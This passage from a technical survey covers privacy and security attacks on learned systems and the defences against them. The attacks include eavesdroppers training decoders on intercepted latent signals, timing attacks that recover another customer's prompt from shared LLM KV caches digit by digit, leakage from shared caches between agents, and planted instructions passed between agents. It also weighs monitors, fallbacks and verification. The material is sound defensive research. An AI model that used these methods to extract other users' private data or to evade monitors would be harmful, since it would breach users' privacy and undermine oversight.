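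An operator could use a manifest together with HandoffGuard. The manifest would let the operator reject caches from unapproved sources, so an attacker would first have to take over an approved source. Neither defence restores the target's ability to complete a normal task while ignoring an instruction in text that another model encoded.

### How far cache transfer is in use

According to Baser and colleagues, production systems already move and reuse caches between copies of the same model. For example, one server may prefill a prompt and another generate the answer. A single operator normally controls the machines involved, so an attacker would usually have to compromise one of them, or the storage that holds the caches, to tamper with a cache.

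Transfer between different models is much newer. Heo and colleagues' mapper is a research prototype, and Baser and colleagues say hosted services for such transfer are only starting to appear. Neither they nor Brito and Baquero tested their attacks on a deployed service.

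## What learned communication reveals to observers

Most of the attackers described so far change a message, a measurement or a model, but an attacker can also learn private information just by observing the system.

| What the observer learns | What the observer sees | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a message | The signal or cache that carries the message's representation | The encoder or decoder, or enough examples to imitate one |
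| Another user's activity | How long the observer's own requests take | How long they take with and without that activity |
| What a model learned from | The model's choices, sometimes only through their timing | How those choices change when a particular item is in the training data |

### Training a decoder on intercepted signals

Suppose the repair service's phone sends its photo as an unencrypted latent representation, and someone within radio range records the signal. *Rethinking Secure Semantic Communications in the Age of Generative and Agentic AI* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies eavesdroppers by what they know about the models.

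An eavesdropper who has the decoder can run it on the recorded signal **y**. One who has only the encoder E can start with any picture **x**, encode it, and adjust **x** step by step to reduce ‖E(**x**) − **y**‖². A picture that produces nearly the same signal is probably close to the original.

Without access to either model, the eavesdropper can train a decoder D on pairs of known pictures and recorded signals, adjusting its parameters to minimise

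Σ ℓ(D(**y**ᵢ), **x**ᵢ),

where ℓ measures how much the decoded picture differs from the real one. A customer could collect such pairs by sending photos from their own phone and recording the signals with a second radio. The trained decoder would then work on other customers' signals, as long as their phones use the same encoder.

Tang and colleagues' fourth eavesdropper has no information about the models and trains on public data. They say this attack remains possible, but they tested picture recovery only for an eavesdropper with the encoder and one who had to learn the reverse mapping. In the experiments on cooperating vehicles, separately trained networks developed different codes even when they had the same design, which is a reason to doubt that the attack would work.

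A generative model can fill in details that the signal has lost, though some of the added detail may be plausible but wrong. When Tang and colleagues added a pretrained image generator to the attack in which the attacker knows the encoder, a standard measure of structural similarity improved by up to 20%. In a separate demonstration, a language model that can also interpret images inferred a location from a partly recovered picture and suggested what the user might do next. This single example doesn't show how often such guesses are right.

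### Why a noise-tolerant decoder helps the eavesdropper

Giving the intended receiver a clearer signal than the eavesdropper can protect a radio link. This works well with a conventional error-correcting code, which fails abruptly once the signal becomes too weak. If the code needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, a receiver at 10 decibels can recover a transmitted photo, while an eavesdropper at 6 gets mostly errors.

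DeepJSCC, which sends a latent representation directly as signal strengths, has no such sharp limit. Training it with noise makes the picture get worse gradually as the signal weakens. The same is true of an eavesdropper's copy, so even a blurred photo may still show a face or an address.

In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues simulated a phone sending handwritten digits or small photos over a fading radio channel, and an eavesdropper that trained a classifier on the signals it received. Without a defence, the eavesdropper's accuracy approached and eventually matched the intended receiver's as its signal improved.

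### Whether sending meaning protects privacy

Sending meaning instead of raw data protects only the information that the encoder discards. If a phone classifies a photo and sends only one of ten fault categories, the message contains at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, so nobody can use it to recover a family portrait in the photo's background.

An encoder that lets the receiver rebuild a whole photo has to keep much more information than one that conveys only the photo's category. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels with Learnable Differential Privacy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that private information is often important to a message's meaning, so a semantic encoder tends to keep it while removing redundancy. Even a single category can be private, such as a medical diagnosis.

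An encrypted photo reveals little to an observer except its size and when the phone sent it. Replacing it with an unencrypted representation makes privacy worse, even if the representation contains less information than the photo.

### Training against a simulated eavesdropper

Sagduyu and colleagues' main defence trains the phone and the receiver against an eavesdropper that keeps improving. The eavesdropper first updates its classifier while the encoder stays fixed. The encoder and the receiver's decoder then update to minimise

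L(receiver) − w × L(eavesdropper),

where each L is a loss and *w* sets the importance of privacy. The encoder therefore learns signals that the receiver can use but the eavesdropper finds hard to classify. Repeating the two steps lets each side adapt to the other.

The defence kept the eavesdropper's accuracy below the receiver's over a wider range of conditions, and the receiver still classified the pictures accurately. In one set of tests on small photos, the quality of the receiver's reconstruction changed by at most 0.31 decibels with *w* = 1 and 1.55 decibels with *w* = 10. Losses of that size would mean about 7% and 43% more squared error.

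Sagduyu and colleagues measured only whether the eavesdropper could classify the picture, not whether it could reconstruct it. A more basic limit is that the receiver has no secret key, only a decoder with particular parameters. An eavesdropper with a copy of that decoder and an equally good signal would do just as well. The defence can therefore rely only on the eavesdropper having a worse signal, a worse decoder or too few examples.

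In the second defence, a friendly transmitter adds a small perturbation that misleads the eavesdropper's classifier. The defence uses the same gradient methods that attackers use on neural receivers, and the multi-step version protected better than the single-step one. The transmitter needs a model of the eavesdropper's classifier, so the defence might work less well against an unfamiliar classifier.

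### Learned differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can reveal about its input. A randomised method M has this property with a privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* that it should make hard to distinguish, and any set of outputs S,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

An output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for the other when ε = 1, but up to about 10⁴³ times as likely when ε = 100, which gives no practical protection.

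Adding random noise is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, but it degrades the data as much for the receiver as for the eavesdropper. Chen and colleagues instead trained a network to alter the private parts of a face's latent representation so that the change resembles random noise. A second network at the receiver learns to undo the change.

The table gives the results on a clear channel. The difference score is a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, and lower scores mean they look more similar. A face-recognition system judged whether each recovered face still showed the same person. The informed eavesdropper knew about the defence and trained its own recovery network. The defence protected 12 of the representation's 28 parts in the tests with this eavesdropper and 6 in the tests with the uninformed one.

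| Test | Difference score: receiver, eavesdropper | Judged a different person: receiver, eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.112, 0.112 | 8.8%, 8.8% |
| Uninformed eavesdropper, ε = 1 | 0.120, 0.386 | 14%, 100% |
| Informed eavesdropper, ε = 1 | 0.127, 0.334 | 31%, 100% |
| Informed eavesdropper, ε = 2,000 | 0.114, 0.197 | 18%, 84% |

Protection seems to harm the receiver's faces only slightly when measured by the difference score, but much more when measured by identity. With 12 parts protected and ε = 1, almost a third of the receiver's faces no longer matched the right person.

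The method doesn't meet the definition of differential privacy. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee approximate, but the network they describe takes only the private numbers as input and uses no randomness, so the same face always produces the same transmitted values. The channel adds some noise, but the method doesn't adjust it to the privacy budget. In effect, the method scrambles the face and uses the networks' parameters as the key.

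The informed eavesdropper was also weaker than it could have been. It had to guess which parts needed recovery and applied its network to only 4 of the 12 protected ones. A better attack might train a network on all 28 parts and let it learn which ones to change. Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Encrypting a noisy representation

If the phone sends the latent representation as ordinary bits, standard encryption protects it without changing the reconstructed picture. Channel noise makes DeepJSCC's signals harder both to encrypt and to authenticate.

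Encryption can still work despite noise. Suppose every number lies between 0 and 1. The phone could add a secret random number to each and keep only the part after the decimal point. A value of 0.30 and a secret number of 0.85 would give 0.15. If noise changed this to 0.16, the receiver would subtract 0.85, add 1 and get 0.31. An observer without the secret number would learn nothing about the original value from 0.15. Some quality would still be lost, because noise could turn a value just below 1 into one just above 0.

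Chen and colleagues describe a system that builds public-key encryption into DeepJSCC, and another that processes the representation while it stays encrypted. They say the second performed about as well with encryption as without it, but give no figure for the loss of quality. They object to encryption because it requires extra computing and its keys are difficult to manage. Learned defences have a similar problem to key management, since their operators must still keep the receiver's network secret.

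### Private text in shared caches

The repair service's agents may reveal more by exchanging KV caches than by exchanging text messages. If the reading agent processes a customer's address along with a question about a pump, it can leave the address out of a text summary, but a cache of the whole prompt still contains information about the address.

*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by an observer who can read caches through a compromised agent or a server's logs. The observer knows the model family and trains a decoder to reconstruct the private text that produced the caches.

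LCGuard alters each cache before one agent sends it to another. Its training resembles the defence against a simulated eavesdropper. A decoder learns to recover private text, and the part that alters the cache learns to hinder the decoder while preserving what the next agent needs. A setting, β, determines how much weight privacy gets. The table shows the results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on a privacy benchmark.

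| Method | Attack success | Helpfulness, out of 1 | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing unaltered caches | 87.1% | 0.780 | 72% |
| Training agents to keep private text out of their outputs | 84.5% | 0.612 | 70% |
| Adding random noise | 33.2% | 0.285 | 42% |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 0.710 | 71% |

Checking an agent's text isn't enough, because the cache can reveal information that the text leaves out, as the second row shows. LCGuard protected better than random noise did and kept the agents much more useful, but the observer still succeeded about a fifth of the time.

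Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate test with the same model, task and number of agents, and with β set to 0.25, attack success was between 28.5% and 36.5%, and was higher with stronger decoders. When Asif and colleagues varied β, attack success fell to about 22% only at a setting where helpfulness was between 0.535 and 0.645, not 0.710. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each method's attack and helpfulness figures are identical on two different benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The evidence that unaltered caches reveal private text is stronger than the evidence about how much helpfulness is lost when LCGuard prevents it.

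Stealing a prompt through competition between experts requires an attacker to control the order of requests in a batch. An observer can read a cache without that control, but needs access to the cache. An ordinary customer can observe only their own replies and how long they take to arrive.

### What a query's running time reveals

Databases can often answer the same query using different plans, for example by combining tables in a different order. BAO, a learned query optimiser, predicts which plan will be fastest and learns from the queries it has run. All the database's users share the same model, so one user's queries can change the plans BAO picks for another's.

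Schuster and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this to find out if someone had recently run a particular query. The attacker knows the database's contents and how BAO works, and can send queries, but can't see anyone else's. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the target query in advance with each available plan and records how long each takes.
2. The attacker trains private copies of BAO on different sets of queries to learn which plans it tends to pick when the target is among them and when it isn't.
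3. The attacker sends the target query to the real database, works out the plan from the running time, and judges which of the two cases is more likely.

A measurement accurate to one second is enough, because the target queries are complex and their plans take noticeably different times.

The simulated attack used 167 target queries. For each one, Schuster and colleagues trained BAO on 100 randomly chosen queries, and again after replacing one of them with the target. They repeated this 50 times with different queries and starting parameters.

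They measured the results by precision and recall. For the answer "not run", precision is the share of such answers that are correct, and recall is the share of runs without the target that the attacker identifies. Suppose BAO picks a certain plan in 40 of 50 runs without the target and in 4 of 50 runs with it. An attacker who answers "not run" whenever that plan appears has a precision of 40/44, or 91%, and a recall of 40/50, or 80%.

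The answer "not run" had a precision between 0.9 and 1 for more than 40% of the targets. Its average recall was highest among targets with a precision between 0.8 and 0.9. For the answer "run", average recall fell as precision rose, so the attacker could be confident in it only by missing more of the queries that someone had run.

These figures probably overstate how much a real attacker would learn. Schuster and colleagues picked the plan with the highest precision for each target. A plan that appeared only once, in a run without the target, would have a precision of 100% but a recall of only 2%. The experiment also made runs with and without the target equally common. If someone had recently run the target in only one case out of 20, an attacker who always answered "not run" would be right 95% of the time without measuring anything. In the example above, if an attacker answered "run" whenever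 BAO picked any other plan, that answer would then be right only about 19% of the time.

Still, the experiment shows that a single query among 100 can leave a detectable trace. BAO is useful because running a query changes how the database handles similar ones later, and an attacker can detect that change. Training on larger batches might reduce the effect of each query, but BAO would probably adapt more slowly. Schuster and colleagues suggest differentially private training against some attacks, but warn that a shared system can't adapt to its users without revealing something about them.

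A conventional optimiser that ignored past queries wouldn't leak in this way. But ordinary caches also leak through timing, so removing BAO wouldn't remove every timing leak.

Schuster and colleagues' timing attack on other users' keys worked similarly. The index they attacked, PGM, fits layers of straight lines to all users' keys, and the number of layers affects how long a lookup takes. The attacker could therefore tell which of two distributions another user's keys followed. PGM guarantees a limit on how slow its operations can become, but smaller differences in timing can still reveal information.

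### How a fast reply reveals another customer's prompt

Language-model servers can save time by keeping the KV cache of an earlier prompt and reusing it when a new prompt starts with the same text. If customers share these caches, a customer can infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Suppose another customer has typed "My account number is" followed by six digits. The attacker sends the same opening with a guess for the first digit and measures how long the model takes to begin its answer. A shorter delay suggests the guess was right, so the attacker moves on to the next digit. If the server can reuse caches one digit at a time, finding all six takes at most 60 guesses instead of a million. If the server reuses only larger blocks of text, the attacker would have to guess more text at once.

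*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that turning off cache sharing could make the first word of an answer take up to 14 times as long to arrive for a 10,000-token prompt. Operators share caches to avoid this delay, but the difference in timing also lets an attacker detect reuse. The leak doesn't require a learned rule for choosing what to reuse, because the server can compare the text. Limiting reuse to each customer's own requests would prevent the leak between customers, but the server would have to repeat work on text that many of them send.

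CachePrune shares the cache for only part of each prompt. After the model answers, a detector marks names, account numbers and other sensitive tokens. The server doesn't share the cache for those tokens, so guessing them correctly doesn't make the reply faster. The server divides the rest of the prompt into segments that other prompts can reuse, even in a different position. Because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it, the server recomputes about a quarter of each reused segment to keep the answers accurate.

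Wu and colleagues tested the defence on 200 examples from each of three datasets, against an attacker who could make unlimited guesses. The attacker recovered none of the marked tokens directly, but used the surrounding text to guess 2.2% of them exactly and to find something with a similar meaning for 6.4%.

CachePrune began answering 2.4 to 4.5 times sooner than a server that shared nothing. Answer quality was slightly lower on two datasets and unchanged on the third. The speed test favoured CachePrune because the server had already processed an almost identical prompt, with only the sensitive words changed. In real conversations, where prompts overlap less, CachePrune could reuse 31% to 50% of the cache even with privacy protection turned off.

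The direct test produced a zero because the server is designed never to share a marked token. That result doesn't cover tokens that the detector misses, and when Wu and colleagues deliberately added such mistakes, the attacker recovered more private text. A detector that looks for names and numbers may also overlook a sentence such as "the machine broke while I was in hospital". The server also computes some reusable segments after the model has read the sensitive tokens, so the segments' keys and values may contain traces of those tokens. The tests measured only what an attacker can learn from reuse, not whether those traces could affect another customer's answer.

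Reusing even public text between customers can reveal something private. If the repair service's agent loads the manual for a particular insulin refrigerator, another customer might infer from a fast reply that someone recently asked about that model. The company could avoid this by reusing only the instructions that come before every customer's question, since they are the same whatever anyone asks.

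## Defences outside the learned model

An operator can protect a learned component without making the model harder to fool. Authentication is the most mature such defence because internet protocols already include it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The table shows which versions of the attacks from earlier sections authentication would stop.

| Target | What authentication stops | What still works |
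|---|---|---|
| Rate controller | An outsider forges acknowledgments | An attacker on the path delays or drops real packets |
| Q-routing | A stranger sends false delay estimates | An admitted router sends them under its own name |
| Pytheas | Someone alters a customer's quality report in transit | Bots with real accounts report poor quality |
| Jamming detector in O-RAN | An unknown program writes to the database | An approved xApp with write permission alters a measurement |
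| Cooperating vans | Someone changes a message between two vans | A van under an attacker's control sends a harmful message |
| Language-model agents | Someone rewrites a request between agents | An honest agent signs a request that contains a planted instruction |

The same limit applies to signed KV caches.

Signing a packet's departure time would help a rate controller only a little. If the clocks at both ends agree, the receiver can calculate that a packet took 80 milliseconds, and an attacker can't make the delay look shorter. But the receiver can't tell whether the packet spent that time in an ordinary queue or in an attacker's router. Similarly, numbering packets lets the receiver detect that one is missing but not who dropped it.

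Authentication would be more useful for traceroute, which engineers use to find the path packets take. Meier and colleagues point out that routers' replies to traceroute are not authenticated, so an attacker can rewrite them to show engineers a false map of the network. Signatures would stop this attacker, but not a hostile operator whose routers sign false replies.

A device in the middle of the network often can't check signatures. Blink, for example, watches connections between other people's computers and doesn't have their keys. Meier and colleagues also noted in 2019 that authenticating such signals would require changes to widely used protocols, and that programmable network devices lacked the necessary cryptographic operations.

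### A supervisor with five points of intervention

Meier and colleagues propose an external supervisor that checks whether the signals reaching a data-driven system are plausible and limits what the system can do. They compare the system to a driver and describe five places to intervene:

1. **Inputs.** The system can authenticate signals, combine several independent ones, or send test packets to confirm them.
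2. **Program code.** Engineers can test the program with automatically generated hostile traffic, or analyse it to find sequences of packets that cause insecure behaviour.
3. **Range of decisions.** A model of normal network behaviour can limit how far the system may change its state.
4. **Checks during operation.** The system sends its current state to the supervisor, which estimates the risk of manipulation and returns the permitted next steps.
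5. **Secrecy of the control logic.** The operator can hide the rules or vary them over time.

Each of these defences has a difficulty. One attacker may be able to influence two signals that look independent. Verifying network programs that remember past traffic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every such program. Secrecy conflicts with Meier and colleagues' assumption that attackers know everything except the keys, and they recommend it only as an extra layer.

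Orca has a simple version of the third measure built in. It sets the congestion window to

W = 2^(2a) × W(TCP),

where W(TCP) is the window that ordinary TCP suggests and *a* is the neural network's output, between −1 and 1. The network can therefore multiply or divide TCP's window by at most 4. If TCP suggests 100 packets, Orca must choose between 25 and 400. This range is still wide enough for serious mistakes. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, recorded a case in which TCP suggested more than 100 on a link with little delay, but Orca kept reducing the window to below 50.

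The fourth measure adds delay. Meier and colleagues want the supervisor to run outside the data plane, because the devices that forward packets have too little computing power for complex checks. If a check takes 5 milliseconds, about 4,000 full-sized packets pass over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in that time. Blink would send those packets down the broken path if it waited for approval after a real failure, but if it rerouted before the check, an attacker who faked a failure would divert them.

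Waiting 5 milliseconds would be acceptable for a traffic-engineering system that plans several minutes ahead, but not if every packet had to wait that long. Meier and colleagues do not specify which decisions can go ahead without approval. They did not build a supervisor, so its accuracy and delay are unknown.

### Rules that override single decisions

REGUARD, the system described in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, adds protective rules to a finished controller without retraining it. It first searches for network conditions *e* that give the highest regret,

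R(e) = J(reference; e) − J(controller; e),

where J is the total reward. The reference is whichever of several established algorithms does best under those conditions. Conditions that are bad for every algorithm give little regret, so the search finds failures that a better decision would have avoided.

The tests covered Sage, the load balancer Park, and Pensieve, a neural network that picks the quality of each piece of a streamed video. The search found conditions in which these controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than the reference. In one example, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's on the same link.

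Many of the failures came from a few repeated mistakes. For instance, Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. REGUARD compares the controller's decisions with the reference's and turns recurring differences into rules, such as backing off in a certain state. A rule changes a decision only when the current measurements match its pattern.

These rules reduced the gaps by 79% to 85%, leaving gaps of roughly 6% to 13%. The controllers performed as well as before in normal conditions. Further training was less successful. It improved Sage in the difficult case, though not to BBR's level, and made it worse on a benchmark where it had done well.

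The researchers also repeated the search against the protected controllers, and the worst gaps it found were much smaller. This is good evidence that the rules correct real weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out other serious ones. REGUARD's formal guarantee is a lower bound on the worst case, so the largest gap may be bigger than the guarantee establishes. An attacker who knows the rules might also create measurements that trigger one of them when the original decision was right.

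### Handing over to a fallback

REGUARD corrects individual decisions. A monitor can instead hand over all control to a *fallback*, a simpler, trusted algorithm.

Suppose the repair service's fallback sends at 100 megabits per second whether or not anyone is attacking. The learned controller sends at 120 in normal use but only 20 under attack, so it either gains 20 over the fallback or loses 80. A monitor switches to the fallback in time for half of all attacks. If attacks take up a share *p* of the time, and there are no false alarms, the average gain over the fallback is

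20(1 − p) − 0.5 × 80p = 20 − 60p.

The learned controller is better on average only if attacks take up less than a third of the time. If they take up 1% of the time, the average gain is 19.4 megabits per second. But the attacker decides how often to attack, and continuous attacks make *p* equal to 1. The company then sends at 60 megabits per second on average, 40 less than with the fallback alone.

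The expected loss of 40 also depends on the monitor missing attacks at random. An attacker who finds a method the monitor always misses can use it every time, raising the loss to 80.

Keeping the fallback active for a while after each alarm reduces the damage from attacks that the monitor sometimes catches. Suppose the monitor has a 50% chance of catching the attack in each second, and each alarm triggers ten seconds of fallback. A continuous attack then succeeds for an average of one second before each alarm, so the average loss falls from 40 to 80/11, or about 7.

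However, false alarms reduce the gain more when each alarm lasts longer. If the monitor raises one in 1% of the normal seconds it checks, the average gain in normal use is 19.8 when each alarm lasts one second, but about 18.2 when it lasts ten. An attacker could also cause alarms deliberately. If the fallback withstood the attack, this would remove only the learned controller's advantage, but hand-written algorithms have weaknesses too. An attacker who knows how to slow down CUBIC might cause an alarm to make CUBIC take over.

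### Proving a single property

A monitor checks for problems while a system runs, but *formal verification* can rule out some of them beforehand. A verifier tries to prove that a trained neural network has a given property for every input in a certain range. For a rate controller, one useful property is that persistent packet loss does not raise the sending rate.

Suppose loss has stayed at *x* per cent for several measurements, where *x* can be any number from 10 to 20. A toy controller with two neurons changes its rate by

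h₁ − h₂ + 5 megabits per second, where h₁ = max(0, x − 10) and h₂ = max(0, x).

Separate tests can't cover every value of *x*, so *interval bound propagation* calculates with ranges instead. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 10, and h₂ between 10 and 20. Combining the extremes gives a lower bound of 0 − 20 + 5 = −15 and an upper bound of 10 − 10 + 5 = 5 for the change in rate. Because the upper bound is above zero, this calculation doesn't prove the property.

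The result is too pessimistic because h₁ reaches 10 only when *x* is 20, while h₂ is 10 only when *x* is 10. Splitting the range makes the calculation more accurate. The change lies between −10 and 0 both for *x* between 10 and 15 and for *x* between 15 and 20, so the controller never speeds up in response to persistent loss of 10% to 20%.

This proof doesn't protect against an attacker on the path who drops 15% of the packets, because the controller responds by slowing down, as the property requires. A proof about how a controller reacts to its measurements doesn't establish that the measurements reflect the true state of the network. The certified method for cooperating agents combines decisions from many subsets of messages and tolerates false inputs, but only from a limited number of senders.

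### Verifying sequences of decisions

A controller can also fail through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The verifier whiRL (2021) can check such sequences. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the second version of whiRL to Aurora, Pensieve and the resource scheduler DeepRM.

The tool includes several methods of proof. *Bounded model checking* searches for a bad outcome within a fixed number of steps. *k-induction* can cover runs of any length. It checks that a property holds for the first *k* steps, then proves that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. The researchers used both methods on Aurora and Pensieve, but didn't use k-induction on DeepRM. All the experiments ran on a six-core desktop computer.

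Verification was feasible partly because the neural networks were small. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, Aurora has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Pensieve's first layer has 384 neurons and 128 filters, and its second has 128 neurons. Canopy's controller has two layers of 256 neurons. All three networks are tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters.

Even a small controller can be hard to verify if the property covers many inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues gave another leading verifier ten minutes to check one property on three versions of Aurora, and it ran out of time on all three. Proving anything about Sage's throughput would also require a precise model of how its decisions affect queues, how the queues affect its next measurements, and how other traffic changes both. The REGUARD researchers consider this prohibitively difficult, so they search for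 failures instead.

### Training a controller to be provable

If a verifier rejects a trained controller, the engineer may have to train another, which could also fail. Yang and colleagues therefore used verification during training. Their controller, C3, is an early version of Canopy.

A simple pass or fail gives training little to work with, because most controllers fail at first. C3's verifier instead gives a score, the share of the calculated output range that the property allows. In the toy example, the unsplit range ran from −15 to 5, and three quarters of it lay at or below zero, so the score would be 0.75. *Canopy* calls this approach quantitative certification. Training then maximises

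(1 − λ) × (usual reward) + λ × (verifier's score),

with λ set to 0.25 in the main tests.

The main property is that the congestion window must not grow when queuing delay has been high for several steps, and must not shrink when the delay has been low. Yang and colleagues checked this at every step of their tests, splitting the range of delays into 50 pieces. C3 fully passed the high-delay part at 50% to 66% of steps, depending on the type of link, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as Orca. It might still have obeyed the rule at the other steps, because interval calculations can be too conservative. But an operator who used a failed check as an alarm would switch to the fallback very often.

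The proofs also vary only the queuing delay, over a range of values, and hold throughput, loss and the other inputs at their measured values. They therefore don't cover an attacker who changes several measurements together. They don't cover properties of a sequence of decisions either, because proving those would require a model of how the network responds.

Yang and colleagues trained a second version of C3 to change its window by no more than 1% when the delay measurement was wrong by up to 5%. This version met that limit at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Random errors of up to 5% reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18% and C3's by at most 2%. Random errors are a weaker test than errors chosen by an attacker, although *CCLab* later found that Canopy also held up well against chosen errors.

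The main version had shorter delays than Orca, but on highly variable links with large buffers it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delay by another 42% and utilisation by about 10%. Training also took almost five times as long as Orca's, though the extra time is needed only when training the controller.

### Where the properties come from

Experts usually hand-write the rules for what a controller should never do, and they tend to cover only extreme cases. SpecTRA, a tool by Chaudhary and colleagues, derives these rules from records of older algorithms. It divides the possible measurements into small regions and keeps those where all the older algorithms avoided certain choices. It then merges nearby regions into rules.

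It produced 30 rules for Pensieve. One rule requires Pensieve to choose one of the two lowest video qualities when the phone has only 4 to 5 seconds of video stored and recent downloads have been slow. Three versions of Pensieve broke 20, 22 and 28 of the rules. In one case with little stored video and a slow previous download, the largest version chose the highest quality, while a simple older algorithm chose the lowest.

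The single rule that SpecTRA produced for Aurora forbids leaving the sending rate unchanged in certain conditions. It allows any increase, so it wouldn't stop a controller from speeding up during persistent loss. SpecTRA derived the rule from the older algorithms BBR and CUBIC, but they broke it in about a fifth of the test cases where it applied.

The rule applied to at least 74% of those algorithms' recorded decisions, compared with at most 7% for the hand-written properties. But wide coverage has little value if the rule allows nearly everything. Copying older algorithms also limits a learned controller, which can outperform them only by sometimes acting differently. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the generated rules as guidance.

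### How to test a defence

Testing a defence only on existing attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. The filter for gibberish prefixes, for example, failed once attackers searched for prefixes that evaded it. A fair test of a monitor would give the attacker the monitor's rules and alarm threshold, and let the attacker search for new attacks against the whole system. The attacker should also be allowed to try to trigger false alarms, since these can force the system to switch to the fallback.

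Tests also need to assume realistic attacker access. A gradient attack might give Sage measurements that show nearly full throughput and severe, persistent loss at the same time, which REGUARD says can't happen on a real link. A controller that fails only on such inputs may be safe from an outsider who can only send traffic, but it may not be safe from a malicious program that can write directly to its measurements. Researchers could test the stronger attacker first, then limit the search to attacks that a customer, an outsider or someone on the network path could carry out.

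Finally, a defence has to be useful enough to justify the performance it loses in normal use. The table gives average speeds in megabits per second for the repair service's controllers when the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of the normal seconds it checks.

| Controller | Normal use | Continuous attack, half missed | Continuous attack, all missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
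| Learned controller alone | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| With monitor, one-second alarms | 119.8 | 60 | 20 |
| With monitor, ten-second alarms | 118.2 | 93 | 20 |

A test limited to familiar attacks might produce only the first two columns, and the ten-second monitor would look like a clear improvement. The last column matters most if an attacker can study the monitor. A company that can tolerate 20 megabits per second for a few hours might still choose the learned controller, but one that needs at least 80 megabits per second at all times would have to use the fallback.
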